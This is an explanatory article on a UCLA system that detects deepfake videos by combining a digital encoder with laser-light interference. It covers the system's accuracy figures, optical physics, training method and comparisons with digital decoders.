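# The UCLA optical-neural deepfake detector and its 98% accuracy

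## What did the UCLA team report?

A deepfake is a video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Deepfake detectors normally run entirely on computer chips. In 2026, three engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built a detector that does the last part of the calculation with laser light. A neural network on an ordinary computer turns frames from 15 videos into one pattern, which shapes a laser beam. Pairs of light sensors at the far end then classify each of the 15 videos as real or fake in a single pass. In laboratory tests, the system classified an average of 97.79% of videos correctly, which rounds to 98%.

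The engineers are Parnian Ghapandar Kashani and Shiqi Chen, who contributed equally, and Aydogan Ozcan, who runs the laboratory. *Scalable, Energy-Efficient Optical-Neural Architecture for Multiplexed Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) describes their hardware and tests. They posted it as a preprint, a paper made public before journal publication, on 19 May 2026. A later version had appeared in the journal *eLight* by 5 October, when Susan Curtis covered it in Optics and Photonics News's *Optical Processor Focuses on Deepfake Videos* (2026).

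In *To detect deepfake videos, researchers turn to the physics of light* (Physics World, 21 October), Dumé (2026) reported an accuracy of 97.8% and lower energy use than digital networks with similar performance. In *Проверка на свет* (in the Russian daily Izvestia, 4 November), Курбанова (2026) gave the unrounded accuracy of 97.79% and cautioned that practical use would require further tests.

The preprint and the coverage of the journal version give the same headline figure but differ on at least one other result. In the preprint's simulations, adding two specially shaped optical surfaces raised accuracy on a harder collection of face-swapped videos from about 77% to about 88%. Optics and Photonics News gives 89.0% and 95.8% for what looks like the same comparison in the journal version. Anyone quoting the work should therefore say which version a number comes from.

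The design grew out of earlier work in Ozcan's laboratory. One of the group's optical networks recognised digits. According to the science news site SciTechDaily, light carrying the shape of a "5" came out brightest at the sensor assigned to fives. In September 2025, the university's engineering school announced an image generator from the same laboratory. UCLA Samueli's *Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) describes a digital encoding step followed by an optical decoding step that produces the picture. The deepfake detector combines the two ideas. It starts with a digital network and ends with a comparison of brightness.

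### Face swaps, generated clips and the programs that detect them

*Generating and Detecting Deepfakes*, a February 2025 feature in Optics and Photonics News, uses "deepfake" only for material that generative AI has created or manipulated, so ordinary photo retouching doesn't count. Two kinds of deepfake are relevant to the UCLA results.

The 97.79% figure comes from face swaps in Celeb-DF, a public collection of celebrity videos. A face swap replaces the face in a real video with another person's, keeping the original expressions, pose and head movements. Many face-swapping programs use an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. One half compresses a face into a short code, and the other rebuilds a face from that code. Other programs use a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against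 each other improves both.

The second kind has no original footage. A text-to-video model generates the whole clip from a user's written description. Kashani and colleagues made their own examples with Google's Veo 3. Detecting these clips is a different problem from detecting a face swap, which can leave traces where the face joins the original video, such as a colour mismatch around the face or flicker between frames. A fully generated clip has no join, and the UCLA team describe the newest models as largely free of the older artefacts.

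Most detectors are also neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers give the network videos labeled real or fake, and it produces a score for each one. A formula converts the gap between score and label into a penalty, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty. After many rounds, the scores for real and fake videos move apart. The network comes to rely on whatever distinguishes the real training videos from the fake ones, without anyone programming it to check hairlines or blinking. The developers then test it on videos they held back from training, because only those show whether what it learned works on new videos.

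The difference a detector learns between real and fake may be a quirk of one forgery method. 刘 (2026), in *面部动作分析识别深度伪造准确率超95%*, a Chinese news report on a rival approach based on facial movement, explains that the most accurate detectors learn from labelled examples and easily overfit, so they do very well on familiar forgeries and badly on new ones. On clips from OpenAI's Sora 2 video model, earlier detectors did hardly better than chance. An accuracy figure therefore applies to the kind of fake in the training and test sets, which for the 97.79% figure is celebrity face swaps.

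People are poor at spotting AI-generated images without help. Kashani and colleagues cite research in which viewers recognised only about 52–55% of them, when randomly calling half of all images fake would catch 50%. Those were still images, so the figure is only a rough guide to video, where movement offers additional clues. In CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?*, from July 2026, an AI expert said that the old giveaways, such as distorted fingers and unnatural eyes, have largely disappeared. Pal (2026), in *What happens when AI detectors fail?*, reports researchers' finding that structured training can greatly improve people's ability to spot fake faces. But trained viewers cannot check everything that people upload, and automatic detectors are meant to check what they can't.

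### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of fake videos that the detector labels fake, and specificity is the share of real videos that it labels real. Accuracy is the share of all test videos that it classifies correctly.

In laboratory tests, Kashani and colleagues measured an average sensitivity of 99.86% and an average specificity of 95.72%. At those rates, the detector would catch 99.86 of 100 fake videos and wrongly flag 4.28 of 100 real ones. The fractions arise because the rates are averages over many repeated tests.

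| | Called fake | Called real | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fake videos | 99.86 | 0.14 | 99.86% (sensitivity) |
| 100 real videos | 4.28 | 95.72 | 95.72% (specificity) |
| All 200 videos | 104.14 | 95.86 | 97.79% (accuracy) |

Nearly all the detector's errors are on real videos. It misses about one fake in 700 but wrongly flags about one real video in 23, a difference that the overall 98% figure doesn't show. The team consider the imbalance acceptable because they intend the system as a first filter, with a more powerful program rechecking whatever it flags.

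Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity only when the test contains equal numbers of real and fake videos, as this one did. When the numbers are unequal, accuracy can be very misleading. If 10 of 1,000 videos were fake, a program that called every video real would have an accuracy of 99% and a sensitivity of zero.

### Phase, interference and diffraction

The optical half of the system depends on the wave nature of light. A light wave's phase is its position within one cycle, measured from 0 to 2π. Sensors register only brightness, so they cannot measure phase directly.

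Interference turns differences of phase into differences of brightness. When two equal waves of laser light arrive at a point in step, their heights add. Brightness goes with the square of the height, so the point is four times as bright as either wave alone would make it. If one wave arrives half a cycle late, a phase difference of π, the two cancel and the point is dark. For anything in between,

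I = 2I₀(1 + cos Δφ),

where I₀ is the brightness of one wave alone and Δφ is the phase difference. A quarter-cycle delay, for instance, gives exactly 2I₀.

Diffraction is the spreading of light after it passes through a small opening or leaves a finely patterned surface. Because of it, light from one tiny patch of a display does not travel on as a thin, separate ray. It fans out and overlaps with light from the neighbouring patches, and the brightness at any point further on depends on all the phases together:

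I = |Σ aⱼ exp(i(φⱼ + θⱼ))|².

Here φⱼ is the phase that the display gives to patch j, θⱼ is the extra phase that the light picks up on its way to the point, and aⱼ is the light's strength when it arrives. An engineer can choose the phases at the display so that the contributions reinforce each other at one point, making it bright, and cancel at another, leaving it dark. The UCLA system uses this effect to classify videos. Each video has two sensor areas, and the brighter one determines whether the system labels the video real or fake.

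A spatial light modulator, or SLM, sets the phases. It is a small liquid-crystal display whose pixels delay light instead of dimming it. A voltage tilts the liquid-crystal molecules in a pixel, which changes how fast light travels through them, so the light leaves earlier or later in its cycle. The UCLA setup uses a green laser with a wavelength of 520 nanometres, so a delay of half a cycle is 260 nanometres. Its SLM has 1920 by 1080 pixels, spaced 8 micrometres apart, and can change its pattern 60 times a second.

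Light can also pass through a diffractive layer on its way to the sensors, a fixed surface whose relief delays the light by different amounts at different places. Designers train the relief on a computer, much as they would a neural network, and then manufacture it. *eLight* had already published work from UCLA on processors of this kind. *Massively parallel implementation of nonlinear functions using an optical processor* (2025), a press release, describes them as thin, passive structures, meaning that the layers themselves draw no power. Kashani and colleagues write K for the number of layers. The measured 97.79% is for K=0, where the light spreads and interferes across open space without passing through any layers.

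### Easy misreadings

The system uses a laser beam to do calculations that a chip could also do. A neural network first processes the video's pixels, and the beam carries only the resulting numbers. The system does not inspect the lighting in the video for misplaced shadows or impossible highlights, although a headline about "the physics of light" could give that impression.

Other researchers do study or alter the light in the scene. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Want to spot a deepfake?* describes how researchers use a method from astronomy to compare the reflections in a person's left and right eyeballs. A mismatch suggests a fake. In *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (2025), a team at Columbia University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shines imperceptible, modulated light at live speeches so that every authentic recording carries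 a signature. Both methods depend on the light present during filming. The UCLA system would process badly lit and well-lit videos the same way, though it might well be less accurate on the badly lit ones.

Discussing their results on Veo 3 clips, Kashani and colleagues suggest that the optical part is "extracting fundamental physical features" and not merely memorising the marks of particular forgery tools. They infer this from good accuracy after a little retraining. None of the experiments isolates a physical cue, such as a shadow or a reflection, and shows that the verdict depends on it.

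In the experiments, each of the "15 video streams" was a stored clip, from which the computer drew 12 frames at random. One pass of light therefore carried information from 180 frames, combined into a single still pattern on the SLM. A denser design handled 18 videos with 16 frames each, at a measured accuracy of 96.13%. The team names real-time surveillance as one possible use but did not test the system on live video.

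Sampling can also miss a brief forgery that continuous watching would catch on screen. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, so a 4% sample contains 12. If a forger altered just one second and every frame is equally likely to be sampled, there is a little over a one in four chance that all 12 frames miss the altered second. The pattern on the SLM then contains no trace of the forgery. This problem doesn't arise in the same way with Celeb-DF, because its fakes are face-swapped versions of whole clips.

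The preprint describes a test on 210 videos, half of them real and half fake, although Optics and Photonics News reported that the researchers used 15 celebrity videos. The team ran the 210 videos 15 at a time and repeated the test many times with fresh samples of frames. A single run of 15 videos could score 100% or 93.3% but not 97.8%, because each mistake lowers accuracy by 6.7 percentage points.

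## How does the system get from a video to a verdict?

Suppose one of the 15 videos is a ten-second clip of an actor talking to the camera. A computer finds the actor's face in 12 random frames and converts the faces into a phase pattern, which fills about a fifteenth of the SLM. Laser light then carries the pattern to the clip's two sensor areas, and the brighter area determines the verdict.

Kashani and colleagues call the digital half of this process the encoder and the optical half the optical decoder. The hardware figures come from their preprint. Optics and Photonics News describes the same sequence of steps for the journal version.

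### From frames to phases

A small neural network locates the face in each of the 12 frames. The software then crops the frame around the face and standardises the crop, which normally means resizing it to fixed dimensions and rescaling its brightness. Cropping focuses the encoder's limited capacity on the area that a face swap changes, but it removes most of the background. Later steps would therefore find little or no trace of a change made only to the background, such as an altered sign on a wall. A generated video without faces, such as a clip of an empty street, gives the software nothing to crop.

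Each crop goes to two convolutional neural networks in parallel. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights across a picture. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the results. A grid with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large number at a vertical edge and almost zero on plain skin. Later layers repeat the operation on the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger patterns, such as the border between a cheek and the hair.

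The first network takes the image itself as input. It can detect evidence at specific places in the face, such as an abrupt change in colour where a pasted face meets the forehead, or smooth cheeks above a grainy neck.

The second network reads the image's Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions:

F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) exp(−2πi(ux + vy)).

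Here f(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y), u and v are the number of stripes per pixel across and down the picture, and the sum covers every pixel. The size of F(u, v) is the strength of those stripes in the whole picture. Wide stripes correspond to the broad shading of a face, and narrow ones to fine texture.

This helps because some forgeries contain faint regular patterns. Many image generators build a small picture and enlarge it in steps, which can leave a grid too weak to see. For example, a 256 by 256 image might contain stripes that repeat every four pixels and shift the brightness by one step on the usual 256-step scale, hidden under random grain with a typical size of five steps. In the Fourier transform, the stripes all contribute to the same point and add up to 32,768, half the number of pixels. The grain's contributions mostly cancel, leaving about 1,280.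 The stripes are therefore about 26 times stronger than the grain in the transform, even though they are five times weaker in the image.

A regular pattern doesn't prove that a video is fake, because JPEG compression works on blocks of eight by eight pixels and can leave a grid in a real picture. The network has to learn from labelled examples which patterns go with forgery. Other detectors also combine the two views. *DYMAPIA* (Rana and Sung, 2026) uses Fourier spectra together with texture, irregular edges and motion, and reports above 99% accuracy on Celeb-DF. That score is for the whole combination, so it is only weak evidence that the Fourier part helps.

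The encoder joins the outputs of its two networks into one list of numbers, called features, and passes them through an attention gate. A typical gate multiplies each feature by a weight between 0 and 1. The gate recalculates the weights for each frame. If a frame is blurred, the fine grid may have disappeared from its Fourier transform, and the gate can then reduce the weights of the Fourier features so that its output depends more on the image.

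The last layer is fully connected, so each of its outputs is a weighted sum of all the features. Any single phase can therefore depend on evidence from anywhere in the face. The outputs run from 0 up to 2π. This range covers every distinct phase because delaying a wave by a whole cycle leaves it in step with the original, so a phase of 2.5π has the same effect as 0.5π.

The encoder performs about 2.7 billion arithmetic operations per frame. It processes each frame independently, so the digital half never compares one frame with another. Optics and Photonics News reports that the digital networks extract temporal information as well as spatial and spectral information, but in the preprint's design the frames first come together on the display. Flicker would be hard to catch anyway, because 12 frames drawn from 300 are on average about 25 frames apart, which is most of a second.

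### Fifteen videos on one display

The computer places the phase patterns of the 12 frames side by side to make one tile for the video. It does the same for the other 14 videos and assembles the tiles into a single pattern, labeled Φ in the preprint.

Φ measures 1920 by 1056 pixels, or 2,027,520 pixels. The SLM has 24 more rows, which the computer fills with zeros. Dividing the pattern equally gives each video 135,168 pixels and each frame 11,264. Five columns and three rows would divide the area exactly into tiles of 384 by 352 pixels, each about 3.1 millimetres wide and 2.8 millimetres high. This layout also fits the positions Kashani and colleagues mention, with channel 12 near the bottom edge and channel 15 near an edge or corner.

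The encoder may calculate fewer phases than there are pixels. The team lists an "interpolation factor" among the settings it varied between designs, and interpolation normally means filling in values between calculated ones. If so, neighbouring pixels have similar phases, and the pattern is smoother than it would be if each pixel's phase were calculated separately. The smoothness affects how far the light spreads, and therefore how much of it reaches other videos' detectors.

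All 15 videos go through the same encoder. One set of weights can serve every tile because light spreads in the same way from every part of the display. *Snapshot 3D image projection using a diffractive decoder*, also from Ozcan's laboratory, describes how light travels from an SLM through open space as a "spatially invariant" convolution. This is the same kind of operation as the sliding grid in the encoder, except that it uses complex numbers and the laws of optics fix the weights. If a pattern in one tile sends light to a spot one millimetre left of that tile's centre, the same pattern in another tile will send light to a spot one millimetre left of that other tile's centre. Detectors in the same relative position can therefore read any tile.

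Real lenses weaken this symmetry because they distort light more towards the edge of the field. Kashani and colleagues suggest this distortion explains the slightly lower measured accuracy in channels 4 and 15. During testing, they shuffled the videos before each batch so every channel processed a varied set.

### The optical bench

On the bench, the green laser's beam first passes through a cylindrical lens, which shapes it by bending light in one direction only. A polariser then removes any light that does not vibrate along the operating axis of the SLM's liquid crystals. The crystals give the intended delay only to light vibrating along that axis, so any other light would reflect without picking up the pattern and add haze at the sensor.

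Next, a 30× microscope objective focuses the beam onto a pinhole 100 micrometres across. Dust and scratches on the optics make a laser beam blotchy. The light that causes the fine blotches focuses away from the centre of the spot, so the material around the pinhole blocks it. The light that gets through is much smoother. It spreads out until a 200-millimetre focal-length lens makes the rays parallel again. A beam splitter (a partly reflecting mirror) then directs the widened beam onto the SLM.

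The SLM displays 60 patterns a second, so each combined pattern can stay up for 16.7 milliseconds, long enough for the camera's 10-millisecond exposure.

After reflecting off the SLM, the light passes through two lenses, each with a focal length of 100 millimetres. Engineers call this arrangement a 4f system because its standard length is four focal lengths, here 40 centimetres. It recreates the light field from the SLM, including its phases, at a plane further along the bench. The beam splitter and other parts take up the space near the SLM, so this relay gives the light room to spread on its way to the camera.

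One more lens, with a focal length of 125 millimetres, shrinks the result to fit the camera's sensor. The pattern on the SLM measures 15.4 by 8.4 millimetres, while the sensor measures about 11.3 by 7.1 millimetres (1936 by 1216 pixels, spaced 5.86 micrometres apart). "Free space" is a slight simplification because the bench has three lenses between the display and the camera. They relay and resize the light but, unlike diffractive layers, have no trained pattern.

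### How the light spreads

To predict what reaches the camera, engineers describe the light at each point by a complex number U. Its size is the height of the wave and its angle is the phase. Just after the SLM, the light is almost equally strong everywhere and differs only in phase:

U(x, y, 0) = A exp(iΦ(x, y)).

A is the amplitude of the incoming wave, and Φ(x, y) is the phase the SLM applies at the point (x, y). The third number in U(x, y, 0) is the distance the wave has travelled, which is zero at the start.

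A standard way to calculate the light further on is the angular spectrum method. It relies on the same Fourier transform as the encoder, this time applied to the light field and not to a picture of a face:

U(x, y, z) = F⁻¹{ F{U(x, y, 0)} × exp(2πiz√(1/λ² − u² − v²)) }.

The symbols mean:

- F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ is its inverse, which rebuilds a field from its stripes.
- z is the distance from the pattern, measured along the beam.
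- λ is the wavelength, 520 nanometres.
- u and v are the number of stripes per unit of length across and down the field.

The method works because each set of stripes in the field corresponds to a flat wave travelling in one direction. Wide stripes correspond to a wave that goes almost straight ahead, and narrow stripes to one that leaves at an angle. As a flat wave travels, it keeps its shape and strength, and only its phase changes. The exponential in the formula is that change of phase. A computer therefore splits the field into flat waves, advances the phase of each by the right amount and adds them together again.

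If the stripes are narrower than the wavelength, the quantity under the square root becomes negative, and the corresponding wave fades almost immediately instead of travelling. This makes little difference here because each SLM pixel is about 15 wavelengths wide.

The different phase changes turn an invisible pattern into a visible one. If the SLM shows faint phase stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, or 160 micrometres, a camera right at the display would record uniform brightness. As the light travels, the tilted waves from the stripes fall out of step with the wave going straight ahead. After about 2.5 centimetres they are a quarter of a cycle out, and the stripes appear as light and dark bands. After about 4.9 centimetres they are half a cycle out, and the bands vanish again. Stripes of other widths appear at other distances.

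An encoder trained for one distance z could fail at a very different one. Small errors in the distance may not matter, because each detector averages the light over an area. In the team's simulations, shifts of up to 2 millimetres along the beam hardly changed the accuracy.

If there are no diffractive layers, the computer applies the propagation formula once. Otherwise, it adds each layer's phases when the light reaches that layer, then applies the formula again for the next stretch of open space. The brightness at the sensor is I = |U|², where U is the complex light field there.

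### Two detectors for each video

In the experiments, the 30 detectors were areas of a single camera image, and software averaged the brightness inside each area. Kashani and colleagues call a video's two areas the positive and negative detectors and write their readings as I⁺ and I⁻. The differential score is

s = I⁺ − I⁻.

A positive score means fake and a negative score means real.

A case with only two beams of light shows how a phase can decide the verdict. Two equal beams meet at both detectors, and the encoder controls the phase difference φ between them. On the way to the negative detector, one beam travels an extra 260 nanometres, half a wavelength. Wherever the beams reinforce each other at the positive detector, they cancel at the negative one. In suitable units, the readings are

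I⁺ = 1 + cos φ and I⁻ = 1 − cos φ.

| Phase difference φ | Positive detector | Negative detector | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 | fake |
| π/3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 | fake |
| π/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | tie |
| 2π/3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | real |
| π | 0 | 2 | −2 | real |

At φ = π/3, for instance, the readings are 1.5 and 0.5, so the verdict is "fake". The total brightness is 2 in every row because changing the phase only moves light from one detector to the other.

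The real system works the same way but with up to 135,168 phases per video instead of one. The light waves from all 12 frames of the actor's clip add together before the detectors measure them. The system therefore doesn't judge each frame separately and take a vote, and the effect of one frame's pattern on the score can depend on the patterns of the others.

A neural network on a chip can output +3 for a fake and −3 for a real video, but brightness is never below zero. Subtracting one sensor's reading from another's lets the optical system produce positive and negative results too. With only one sensor per video, the engineers would have to choose a brightness above which the verdict is "fake", and any change in the laser could then change verdicts. If the threshold is 1 and a fake video reads 1.05, dimming the laser by 10% lowers the reading to 0.945, and the fake passes as real. With paired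 sensors reading 1.05 and 0.95, the same dimming gives 0.945 and 0.855, so the first is still larger and the verdict stays the same. Stray light that adds equally to both readings doesn't affect the verdict either.

Ozcan's laboratory had already used the scheme in optical networks that recognise images, and it reported in a 2019 paper that the scheme made those networks more accurate.

Subtraction can't remove the effect of uneven lighting. If the positive detector in this example sits in a dim part of the beam and receives 20% less light, its reading drops from 1.05 to 0.84, below the negative detector's 0.95, and the verdict flips. The team therefore corrected the brightness of every image before comparing detectors. They photographed the light with the SLM set to a flat pattern, then blurred the photograph to remove the fine grain while keeping the broad differences in lighting. They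 divided the blurred image by its average brightness to get a correction value for each camera pixel. A pixel with a value of 0.8, for example, normally receives 80% of the average light, so dividing its later readings by 0.8 corrects for this.

The preprint also reports normalised scores, which make bright and dim channels easier to compare. Normalising usually means dividing the difference between the two readings by their sum. For readings of 1.5 and 0.5, that gives 1/2 = 0.5. The result always lies between −1 and 1 and has the same sign as the original score.

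### Training the encoder through simulated optics

Nobody can label the correct phase pattern for a video. The training videos are labelled only "real" or "fake", and those labels apply to the final comparison of brightness, after the light reaches the sensor. The training program therefore has to calculate how a change in the encoder would alter the sensor's readings.

A computer model of the optics makes this possible. The program runs a training video through the encoder, calculates how light would spread from the resulting pattern, and works out the two detector readings and the penalty for the score. It then works backwards, calculating how the penalty would change with each detector reading, how the readings would change with each phase, and how the phases would change with each encoder weight. Every step, including the angular spectrum calculation, is a smooth formula, so the program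 can calculate these changes using ordinary calculus.

The two-beam case shows one round of this. Suppose the video is real but the encoder has produced φ = π/3, so the score is +1 and the verdict is wrongly "fake". A common penalty for a real video is ln(1 + eˢ), which is about 1.31 here. Increasing φ lowers the penalty by about 1.27 per radian. If the program increases φ by half that number, 0.63 radians, φ becomes 1.68 radians. The score falls to −0.22, the verdict changes to "real" and the penalty drops to 0.59. In actual training, the program adjusts the encoder's weights rather than φ itself, and in much smaller steps.

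Kashani and colleagues describe the encoder and optical decoder as jointly trained, but training shapes both only when the decoder uses diffractive layers. Open space has nothing to adjust, so in that design the encoder learns to produce patterns that work with fixed optics.

Other optical engineers use the same approach. *Chromatix*, a paper on software for simulating light, describes a microscope that Deb and colleagues built with an SLM and a neural network. They optimised the SLM's pixels and the network's weights together through a simulation of the microscope. The microscope's optics first compress a three-dimensional sample into a flat image, and the network then reconstructs the sample from that image. In the UCLA system, the network comes before the optics.

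Because the encoder was trained in simulation, the team also did not need to run the bench for every adjustment. However, this training fits the encoder to an idealised bench, so any difference between the model and the real optics, such as a slightly tilted lens, can produce errors that were absent from training. The measured results were close to the simulated ones, which suggests that the model was good enough for this bench.

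One setting, the temperature, applies only during training. The name comes from an analogy with physics and has nothing to do with how warm the equipment is. The program divides the score by the temperature T before calculating the penalty. For a fake video, the penalty becomes

ln(1 + exp(−s/T)).

Dividing by the temperature, T, is useful because optical scores cover a narrow range. Normalised scores, for example, must lie between −1 and 1. With T = 1, even a perfect score of 1 for a fake video leaves a penalty of 0.31. The program therefore keeps adjusting the encoder for videos it already classifies perfectly, and its response to the worst possible mistake is only about 2.7 times as strong. With T = 0.1, the penalty for a perfect score drops to 0.00005, and nearly all the adjustment comes from videos that the system gets wrong or only just gets right. These temperatures are illustrative,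 but they show why dividing by T can speed up training, which is the team's reason for doing it.

After training, the temperature no longer affects the verdict. The verdict depends only on the score's sign, and dividing the score by a positive temperature never changes that sign.

### Keeping 15 videos apart

The tiles touch each other on the display, and the light from each one spreads as it travels. Some light from the actor's clip can therefore land on the next video's detectors, an effect engineers call cross-talk.

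The smaller the source, the wider the spread. Light from a single square pixel of width p fans out to an angle θ on either side before its brightness first drops to zero, where

sin θ = λ/p.

For a wavelength of 520 nanometres and a pixel 8 micrometres wide, θ is about 3.7°. The light spreads 0.65 millimetres to each side after one centimetre, 3.3 millimetres after five and 6.5 millimetres after ten. If the tiles are about 3 millimetres wide, light from one pixel can cross a whole neighbouring tile within five centimetres.

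Light from a tile's 135,168 pixels interferes, and if neighbouring pixels have similar phases, most of it goes nearly straight ahead. For example, a four-by-four block of pixels with the same phase acts as a source 32 micrometres wide, and its light spreads only about 0.8 millimetres to each side after five centimetres. A tile therefore keeps most of its light within its own channel if its phase pattern is smooth, but scatters it if the pattern is rough.

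The camera's distance is a compromise. If the camera is too close, each detector receives light from only a small part of its tile, and most of the 12 frames can't influence the verdict. A detector at the centre of a tile 3 millimetres wide is 1.5 millimetres from the tile's left and right edges, and light from a single pixel at either edge must travel about 2.3 centimetres to spread that far. But a pixel just outside the tile is almost as close to the detector as one just inside it, so a camera far enough away for the detector to collect light from its whole tile also lets it collect some from neighbouring tiles.

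Distance alone can't separate the channels completely, so Kashani and colleagues adjusted it together with the positions of the detectors to keep light from one video from severely disturbing the detectors of the next. Moving a detector away from the border helps because a neighbour's light generally weakens further from its own tile. The two detectors of a pair also need to be far enough apart for the encoder to make one bright and the other dark.

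Even a small leak can matter, because laser light adds as waves. Suppose the stray light reaching a detector is 1% as bright as the light that belongs there. Brightness is proportional to the square of the wave's height, so the stray wave is 10% as high as the main one. If the two arrive in step at some point, their combined height is 1.1 times that of the main wave, which raises the brightness at that point by 21%. If they arrive half a cycle apart, the brightness falls by 19%. Averaging over the detector's area reduces the effect, since the waves usually reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others.

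In principle, the verdict on the actor's clip could depend slightly on which videos share the display with it. The team treats the 15 channels as independent classifiers because the design keeps cross-talk between them low. Shuffling the test videos gave each clip different neighbours from one batch to the next, so the measured accuracy already includes any errors caused by cross-talk.

Packing in more videos makes separation harder. In the 18-video design, each video would get 112,640 pixels, a sixth fewer than before. Accuracy was lower and varied more from channel to channel. The team attributes the lower accuracy to cross-talk between the more tightly packed tiles. Some of the loss could also come from squeezing each face into a smaller pattern, because with 16 frames per video, each frame would have only 7,040 pixels instead of 11,264.

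## How much of the detection is done by the light?

On the UCLA bench, the light performs only the last step of the calculation. The bench has no trained surfaces (K=0), so every value that training adjusted is in the encoder. To make the system tell cats from dogs, the engineers could retrain the encoder and leave the optics unchanged. They chose the camera distance and detector positions to limit cross-talk, and these settings contain no information about what a fake face looks like.

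### What the encoder learns and what open space does

The encoder learns to produce phase patterns that make the correct detector brighter, and the optics turn each pattern into a score. If no light leaks in from neighbouring tiles, the score is

s = Σⱼ Σₖ Mⱼₖ cos(φⱼ − φₖ + μⱼₖ).

Here φⱼ and φₖ are the phases at pixels j and k, and the sums run over all pixels in the tile. The formula follows from squaring the sum of the waves at each detector and subtracting one reading from the other. Training changes the phases but not the constants Mⱼₖ and μⱼₖ, which depend on the wavelength, lenses, distances and detector positions.

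A computer can simulate the light from a tile of 135,168 pixels with far less work than calculating all of its roughly 9.1 billion pairs, because the angular spectrum method uses two Fourier transforms instead. By a standard count, a transform of N pixels takes about 5N log₂N operations, so simulating the light from the whole display takes roughly 0.44 billion operations, or 30 million for each of the 15 videos. The encoder needs 32.4 billion for a video's 12 frames. On this calculation, the light accounts for about 0.1% of the arithmetic. Simulations often surround the pattern with zeros to stop light from wrapping round the edges. Doubling the pattern's width and height in this way raises the share to about 0.4%.

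The light's share looks larger when compared with the digital program it replaces. Kashani and colleagues also built a deep digital decoder, and its calculated energy use corresponds to about 6.8 billion operations per video if they assumed the same energy per operation as for the encoder. That would be 17% of the arithmetic in the all-digital detector. But the percentage depends on the size of the decoder they chose, and a much smaller digital readout might have been enough.

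The optics alone combine the 12 frames, by letting their light overlap. In the formula, this overlap appears in the pairs where pixel j belongs to one frame and pixel k to another. Comparing the system with a plain average of 12 single-frame scores would show how much the overlap helps.

### Replacing the light with a program

The team compared the optical decoder with two digital ones, using the same encoder design each time. One is a deep network with convolutional layers, fully connected layers and nonlinear functions between them. The other is a tree-based classifier, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests on individual numbers, such as whether the seventh is above 0.4.

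| Decoder | Accuracy on Celeb-DF | How the team obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Optical, K=0 | 97.79% | measured on the bench |
| Optical, K=0 | 98.12% | simulated |
| Deep digital | 98.24% | run as a program |
| Tree-based | 62.62% | run as a program |

The deep digital decoder's accuracy was 0.45 percentage points higher than the measured optical result, a difference of about one video in the test set of 210. Light can therefore replace a fairly large digital back end with almost no loss of accuracy, at least on these face swaps.

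The comparison gives no sign that the optics detect clues the encoder missed. They receive only phases, not video frames, so no later step can recover a clue the encoder discards. If the optics made better use of the remaining clues, we would expect them to beat the digital decoder, but they performed slightly worse. The encoder has probably already separated most real videos from most fakes, and both decoders are good enough to use that separation.

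Another experiment in the preprint supports the same conclusion. The team removed some of the encoder's convolutional layers and kept the optical decoder fixed. Accuracy fell by about 5.5%. Sensitivity hardly changed, but specificity fell by about 10.8%, meaning the detector wrongly flagged more real videos.

The tree-based result seems to contradict this. If the encoder does nearly all the work, why did a classifier with the same kind of encoder score only 62.62%, when guessing would score 50%? One possible answer is that phases are an awkward input for a tree. Suppose two patches of the display each have a phase of either 0 or π, and their light meets at one sensor:

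| First phase | Second phase | Brightness (one wave alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | π | 0 |
| π | 0 | 0 |
| π | π | 4 |

The brightness depends on whether the two phases match, so neither phase alone predicts it. A decision tree can learn this by splitting on one phase and then the other, but with thousands of phases the number of combinations becomes unmanageable. A tree also treats phases of 0.1 and 6.2 radians as far apart, even though they are nearly the same because phases wrap around. Interference compares phases directly and avoids both problems.

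The team gave the tree engineered features, which are summary numbers designed in advance, and these may also have lost information. A tree's output jumps from one answer to another, so the usual training method, which makes small adjustments, cannot work backwards through it to improve the encoder. The optical system's encoder had the advantage of being trained through the optics that would later process its patterns.

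The 62.62% result is good evidence that this particular tree was a poor match for the encoder, but weak evidence that the job needs light, since the deep digital decoder also did it. The preprint describes a shared encoder "architecture", so it's unclear whether the team retrained the encoder's weights for the deep digital decoder. If they didn't, that decoder worked well with patterns made for a laser beam.

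### The argument over linear optics

People have argued about how much a trained optical device computes since Ozcan's laboratory published its first one. In *All-optical machine learning using diffractive deep neural networks* (2018), Lin, Rivenson and colleagues trained a stack of diffractive layers on a computer, 3D-printed them and used them to classify images with terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light. They called the device a diffractive deep neural network.

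Fifteen days after *Science* published the paper on "diffractive deep neural networks", Wei, Huang and colleagues (2018) objected to the name. In *Comment on "All-optical machine learning using diffractive deep neural networks"*, they called the proposal remarkable but said that its "perfect linearity and strict passivity" made the comparison with deep learning misleading.

An optical system is linear if two light fields sent through it together produce the sum of what each would produce alone. Each stretch of open space then acts as a matrix P, a table of numbers that multiplies the list of wave values. Each layer acts as another matrix D. The whole device is a chain of multiplications,

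U_out = P D_K P … D₂ P D₁ P U_in = M U_in,

and the chain always reduces to one matrix M. A digital network avoids this because it applies a nonlinear function between layers, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. Without that function, a hundred digital layers would collapse into one as well.

Mengu, Luo and colleagues (2018) gave the laboratory's reply, in rather heated language, in *Response to Comment on "All-optical machine learning using diffractive deep neural networks"*. They accepted that linear layers reduce to a single matrix, but argued that several layers can produce matrices that a single layer in the same space generally cannot. They compared designs with one, three and five layers on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Adding layers improved accuracy, sent a larger share of the light to the correct detector and increased that detector's lead over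 the others. In the original work, adding two layers to a finished five-layer design had raised accuracy on digits to 93.39%.

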